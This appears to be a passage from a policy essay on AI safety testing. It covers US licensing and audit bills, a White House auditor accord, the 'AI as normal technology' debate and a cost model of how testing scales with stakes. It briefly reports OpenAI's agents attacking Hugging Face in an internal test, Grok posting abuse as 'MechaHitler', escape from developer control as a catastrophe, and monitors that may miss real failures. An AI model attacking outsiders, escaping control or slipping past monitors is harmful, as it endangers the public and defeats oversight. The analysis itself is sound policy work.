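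| FRONTIER Act (July version) | A licensed organisation that the developer hires | The developer | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | None normally; 45 or 90 days under an order |
| White House accord | An auditor that the company hires | The company | The company | None required |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before they release an advanced model. It is closer to drug regulation than the other bills are. Hashim and colleagues say that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff's earlier *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

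Under licensing, the delay depends heavily on how many testers the regulator has available. Suppose five developers each submit six models a year and each model takes one team six weeks to test, for a total of 180 weeks of work. Three teams working 46 weeks a year can do 138 weeks of work, enough to test 23 models. After a year, seven models are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait 14 weeks before testing starts. Four teams could just about keep up. If a late release costs a developer $1 billion a month, the fourth team would pay for itself many times over, so developers have a good reason to want a well-funded regulator.

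A deadline would cap the delay but allow some models to be released untested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal of this kind, which would require an evaluation by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, before each release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluation ran late. In the example with three teams, about seven of the 30 models would be released before their evaluations were finished.

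### Government testers or hired ones

The SAFE AI Act draft, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before employees use them and again before release, which would cover the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when a model does something unintended that harms outsiders. CAISI could also limit how quickly a developer's models gain abilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties and let states set stricter rules.

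Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. The delay would give the government time to recruit testers and write standards. But the length of task that the strongest models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models could finish tasks 32 times as long by the end of the 18 months, and standards written at the start might be badly out of date.

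Congresswoman Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on private testers. The July version would divide developers into three tiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on it and report serious safety incidents. Developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, with revenue above $50 million, would have to publish a safety plan and undergo an annual audit. The top tier starts at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, and contains roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

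Companies in the top tier would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The July version defines a catastrophe as an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in which the model did one of several dangerous things, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This standard is loose because a developer can justify a large risk by predicting enormous benefits.

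If the organisation found a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could restrict the model's development, use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The government could renew an order only if it found that the danger remained. Most releases would therefore face no fixed delay.

Breaking the ordinary rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, and defying an emergency order up to $10 million. The smallest company in the top tier earns about $13.7 million a day. The lower penalty is about 7% of that, and a company might accept it for a week to beat a rival. The higher penalty is 73%, which is much harder to ignore. Wilfully defying an order would also be a crime.

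The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on the same subjects. The revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, but still sets no binding federal safety standards.

Supporters of private testing argue that private testers can adapt faster than a government office, a case the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026) made for an earlier draft. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that the necessary tests don't exist yet, so just giving CAISI money to run them won't work. Competition might well produce better methods, but a developer could also choose the least demanding tester, as banks could with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The July version tries to prevent this with licences and an annual report to Congress on whether the testers are independent.

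The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. That seems right for now, because a new testing market with five customers would leave each tester dependent on one or two of them for its income. Drug companies also pay for their own trials, but they can't choose which regulator reviews the results.

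Public testing needn't be expensive compared with what developers spend. Roll Call reports that the earlier draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years, plus licence fees from the private testers. That is about the price of training one or two leading models. Divided equally among five companies, it comes to $20 million each a year, though CAISI also has other work to do. Hiring may be harder than finding the money, because AI companies want the same people. The draft would have let CAISI pay some experts more than normal government rates.

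### Six auditors by the end of the year

The voluntary commitment will take effect first. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors within 28 days. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews will follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The accord is nonbinding, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and companies face no penalty for missing the December deadline, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

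The auditors are due a month before the minimum control standards, so at first they may have to judge each company largely by its own rules. Few organisations have experience of testing the strongest models, and six companies are looking for such auditors at once. If several hire the same one, a fault in its methods could affect all of them, much as one mistake at Irregular exposed outsiders to attacks by several developers' models.

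In a September letter to the Senate, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and allies including Consumer Reports called voluntary commitments a step forward, but one limited to what the companies allow. They want audits to be mandatory and independent. The accord meets neither condition, and a company can presumably replace an auditor whose questions it dislikes.

Hiring an auditor by 31 December would avoid the long wait for legislation. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January, most of its rules would not apply until the middle of 2028. By then, the auditor could have examined the companies' next several models, if the companies gave it access.

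## Could testing costs grow faster than AI capability?

New laws and auditors may change who runs and pays for a test, but not how many trials without a failure a tester needs. That number rises with the stakes, and companies keep giving AI riskier work. Whether the total cost grows faster than AI's abilities depends a lot on the price of each trial. If a computer can run and grade the test, the cost may even fall. If the test needs people, or the newest model working for days, the cost could rise as fast as ability, or faster.

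### The argument for a speed limit

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can change it. They compare AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with driverless cars. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and its mistakes hurt nobody. Driverless cars also learn in a loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But their development took over two decades because safety limited how much larger each round of driving could be than the last.

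Suppose a company starts with 1,000 miles on public roads and wants to work up to the 275 million that RAND calculated. If it can safely double the distance each round, it needs about 18 rounds, or four and a half years at three months each. If it can safely drive ten times as far each round, it needs six rounds, or 18 months. Faster computers don't change either figure unless they make larger steps safe.

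Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever errors have serious consequences and simulations are poor. To learn which drugs or economic policies work, AI will probably need experiments on people, and they think societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let those experiments grow quickly. AI may also have to learn the same job separately in each organisation, because much of what employees know isn't written down and privacy rules restrict sharing.

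As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor point to about 50 cases where decisions about people rely on statistical predictions, such as which defendants will reoffend. Most still use simple methods that are decades old, and they think a major reason is that complex models are harder to check. They also cite Epic's sepsis program, but the problem there was too little testing, not slow adoption.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on loosening the limits. They agree that clinical trials could hold up new medicines however quickly AI discovers them, but they go on to ask how to make trials faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. Simulation can't yet replace patients, but the RECOVERY trial showed that trials can be improved without it.

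### Learning a job and proving it safe

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra and Narayanan debated whether AI must learn slowly from real use. Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, suggested that models might learn mostly from games, code and work inside AI companies, then transfer those skills to messier jobs. In her illustration, 10 million practice runs on video games might cut the real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from 10 million to 10,000. She also suspected that agents are unreliable because they lack one or two key abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes. If so, adding those abilities could make agents reliable without years of data collection.

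The AI Futures Project, which expects very rapid AI progress, makes a similar point about driving in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months. AI has needed far longer because it learns less from each example, but its ability to learn from examples may improve.

Testing could remain expensive even if both replies are right about learning. The rule of three does not depend on how a system learned. A car that learned to drive in 20 hours and one that took 20 years would each need 275 million miles without a death to support the same claim. People let teenagers drive after a short test partly because they know from long experience roughly how often teenagers crash, but they have no such record for a new kind of AI driver.

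Testing could become cheaper if simulations had correctly predicted real failures for many earlier systems, because testers would then have good grounds to trust the simulation of the next one. But someone would first have to collect data on those real failures.

Narayanan named several developments that would count against the speed limit or change his mind about how suddenly AI could affect the world:

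- Training on games that carries over to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations.
- An agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell.
- A real-world skill developed mostly in a laboratory, such as driving a car or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.
- AI companies letting AI make decisions across much of their own business, including purchasing and moving large sums.
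- A general personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that works without special setup and that people want to use.

The personal assistant looks closest, now that OpenAI has opened Dots to ordinary subscribers. But Dots still need the user's approval to make payments, so they aren't yet evidence that an agent can safely handle money alone.

AI companies also rely heavily on their own models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and that agents now delegate hours of work to other agents. These agents have less authority than Cotra described, which included broad authority over money and staff. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defended his framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI improving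 itself.

AI Futures also objects that the least cautious adopters will set the pace of adoption. Its main example is what it describes as an untested update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took Grok down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions afterwards. The incident shows that a large company can release a badly tested system and keep its users, but one example can't establish how common this is.

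AI Futures also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that many such uses are mundane. In a survey they cite, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys probably measured different things, and both are old. Still, 12% is a lot of doctors, and AI Futures is right that many didn't wait for an institution to test the tool.

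### A simple model of rising costs

A tester needs n = 3H/r clean trials, where H is the harm of one failure and r is the expected harm per use that people will tolerate. If each trial costs c, the total is

3cH/r

If H grows by a factor of g each year, c falls by a factor of f, and r stays the same, the total cost changes by a factor of g/f each year.

In this example, three tests each start with H at $1,000 and r at $1, so each needs 3,000 trials. We assume H grows tenfold a year, about as fast as the length of the tasks the strongest models can finish.

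The first test is computational. An insurer uses AI to approve claims, and each year it trusts AI of the same ability with larger claims. A trial costs $1 at first, and its price falls by a factor of 13 each year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of falling prices.

In the second, a developer tests its newest agent on office jobs at $100 a run. Computing gets cheaper, but each new agent does longer jobs, so the cost of a run stays at $100.

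The third is a live trial. A chain of clinics tries an AI tool on patients at $200 each, and this cost rises by 5% a year.

| | Insurance claims | Newest agent | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in cost per trial (f) | 13 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Yearly change in total cost (g/f) | 0.77 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Year 1 | $3,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Year 2 | $2,300 | $3 million | $6.3 million |
| Year 3 | $1,800 | $30 million | $66 million |

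The insurer's cost falls only if a computer can mark the answers. If a person also checks each answer for 10 cents, the total rises from $3,300 in the first year to about $32,000 in the third, nearly all of it for checking. Making one part of a test cheaper eventually saves little if another part stays the same price.

The developer's costs could rise much faster than the table shows. If jobs become ten times as long each year and the cost of a run rises in proportion, the total cost grows 100-fold annually and reaches $3 billion in the third year.

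Time may be a bigger problem than money for the clinics. Enrolling the 300,000 patients needed in year 3 would take seven years at the pace of the Kenyan trial. The expected damage from a system at the limit is also 3H, so it grows tenfold a year no matter how cheap the trials become.

Slower growth in stakes makes a large difference. If H only doubles each year, the insurer's cost falls by 85% a year, while the other two costs roughly double annually.

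### Faster than what?

The table assumes that stakes grow exactly as fast as capability. To relax this, let A be the length of task an agent can finish, and suppose H is proportional to A^k. If k is 1, an agent that can do tasks ten times as long can do ten times the harm. If k is 2, it can do 100 times the harm. When A grows by a factor a each year, the cost of testing multiplies by a^k/f, so it grows faster than capability if

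a^(k − 1) > f

If a is 10, the cost of testing the newest agent grows faster than capability whenever k is above 1. The cost of the insurer's test grows faster than capability only if k is above about 2.1.

But k also depends on what the agent can access, so companies partly choose how quickly the stakes rise. An agent that can work alone for a week may do far more harm with access to the payroll than with access to a calendar. The comparison also depends on how people measure capability, because a score out of 100 can't grow tenfold every year as task length can.

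Comparing the cost of testing with what the system earns is more useful. If an agent handles payments ten times as large and earns ten times as much in fees, a tenfold rise in testing costs takes the same share of its income. The number of jobs also matters, because $30 million of testing adds 3 cents to the cost of each job if there are a billion jobs, but $3,000 if there are 10,000. Rising costs are therefore hardest on small companies and on rare uses with high stakes, such as treating an uncommon disease.

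### Reusing evidence and limiting harm

The model assumes that a company must run all the required trials from scratch each time the stakes rise. If earlier trials still count, a company that has run 30,000 and now needs 300,000 must run 270,000 more, only 10% fewer than if it started over. When the required number of trials grows by a factor of g, earlier trials can cover at most 1/g of the new total.

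Reusing old evidence saves many more trials when changes are frequent and small. Suppose the company makes the same tenfold increase in twelve monthly steps, with a new version of the system at each step. Testing every version from scratch would take about 1.5 million trials over the year. If all the old evidence carried over, the company would still need only 270,000 new trials.

Counting all the evidence from old trials assumes that no update has made the system worse, which testers can't know in advance. A sensible company might count old trials in full for the parts it hasn't changed and start again for the rest. This is difficult with a language model, because retraining it to write better emails may also change how it handles money. Companies save money by counting old evidence generously, so someone else should probably decide how much of it counts.

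A hard limit on what the system can do makes many of the trials unnecessary. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. These curbs limit the damage from a faulty trading program even if nobody has found the fault. A bank could similarly cap an agent's payments at $1,000. As long as the agent can't get round the cap by making many payments, H stays the same however capable the agent becomes. The bank gives up the profit from larger payments that the agent might have handled well.

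Independent checks can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. If a failure costs $100,000 and r is $1, the tester needs 300,000 clean trials. If a monitor catches at least 99% of the agent's failures, the agent can fail up to once in 1,000 uses, and 3,000 clean trials are enough to show that it meets this limit. By the rule of three, showing that the monitor misses no more than 1% takes about 300 planted failures, all of which it must catch. The total is about 3,300 trials instead of 300,000. This works only if the planted failures resemble real ones. A monitor built from the same model as the agent might catch every planted mistake but miss real ones that both models would rate as correct.

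Mathematical proof needs no trials, but it does need an exact description of correct behaviour. An engineer can write that description for a program that sorts a list, but probably not for an AI assistant that advises doctors.

### Waiting longer or testing less

When a test becomes more expensive, a company can delay release until the test is finished or release the system with less evidence. As the stakes rise, the same number of trials may no longer be enough. Suppose the developer in the table never spends more than $300,000, so it runs 3,000 trials every year, and every model passes. By year 3 the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, but each failure now does $100,000 of harm instead of $1,000, so the possible harm per use has risen from $1 to $100. The developer's safety reports may look just as good as before.

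Whether the developer does the full test depends on who pays for the harm. Suppose customers will use the year 3 model for a million jobs, and its failure rate is at the limit the short test allows. The expected harm is then $100 million. The full test would make sure it was at most about $1 million, a saving of $99 million. That test costs about $30 million more than the short one and delays the release by two months, which loses another $40 million in income, for a total of about $70 million. A developer that has to pay for all the harm should wait, but one that expects to pay for half would save only $49.5 million, so it would release the model after the short test.

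Liability makes companies pay for more of the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to wait. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide lists malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation among the reasons most doctors don't hand their decisions to a chatbot. But a company can't pay more than it has, so liability influences small companies least when the potential damage is greatest. A startup with $2 million in the bank, for example, has little financial reason to care whether a failure would do $20 million or $200 million of damage.

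Competition usually favours less testing because it makes delay more expensive. During the two months, the developer might permanently lose customers to a rival. Competition could favour better testing if customers could compare products on safety, but someone choosing an office agent can rarely tell a good test from a bad one. Public crash rates, like Waymo's, make comparison easier, but only if competitors publish theirs too.

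The effect of regulation depends on what happens when the evidence is missing. A drug company can't sell a drug until it has finished its trials, so missing evidence usually causes delay, which partly explains Eroom's law. If a rule instead lets an AI developer release its model when the government's evaluation runs late, the result is less testing.

Insurance can reward companies for testing before anything goes wrong. For the year 3 agent, the possible loss per use is $100 after 3,000 clean trials and $1 after 300,000. An insurer that charges for the worst case consistent with the evidence would give the developer a large discount for the longer test.

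Insurers normally set prices from past claims, and a new kind of AI system has none. They also rely on their customers' losses coming at different times, but a failure shared by every copy of a model can cause many losses at once. Insurers may therefore refuse to cover AI at all. The system then can't be used where the law requires insurance, as it usually does for cars, but elsewhere the company can carry on uninsured.

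Waiting isn't always safer. At Waymo's reported crash rates, people have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. Kapoor and colleagues use resistance to driverless cars as an example of caution that blocks progress. That is fair for cars with a long record of fewer crashes, but Waymo had no such record when it began. A few months of extra testing does much less harm when it delays an agent that would save an accountant an hour a week.

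### Capability in the laboratory and in use

Turning the formula round gives the highest stakes that a testing budget B can support:

H = rB/(3c)

With r at $1 and trials at $100 each, a budget of $30 million supports uses in which one failure does up to $100,000 of harm. If the budget doubles every year and the other figures stay the same, that limit also doubles every year. After three years the limit is eight times as high, while an ability that grows tenfold a year is 1,000 times as great. A model could then be able to do a lot of work that nobody can responsibly give it.

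This distinction narrows some of the disagreement about AI's speed. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI research is mostly code and computing, and a failed experiment usually wastes only machine time, so the cost of clean trials does little to slow it. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because products and institutions would still take time. Patel could be right about progress in the laboratory and Narayanan and Kapoor about adoption in hospitals, because even an AI as good as the best doctor would need a trial to show how often it makes a fatal mistake.

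AI Futures expects very capable AI to help remove obstacles outside the laboratory, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It might also design better simulations and more efficient trials. But persuading a regulator to skip a trial would speed up approval without showing how often the system fails.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they say in their guide that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. The attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test, and the training pauses that followed slowed development too. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

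Testing costs also don't restrain criminals. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. A hacker whose agent fails nine times out of ten can try again, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best.

They therefore want governments to spend more on resilience, such as finding weaknesses in hospital and power-grid software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders more time. They also point out that defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. But a hospital can't let an agent repair the software that runs its intensive care unit without first checking that the repair is safe. Attackers can skip that check, so expensive testing slows defenders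 more.
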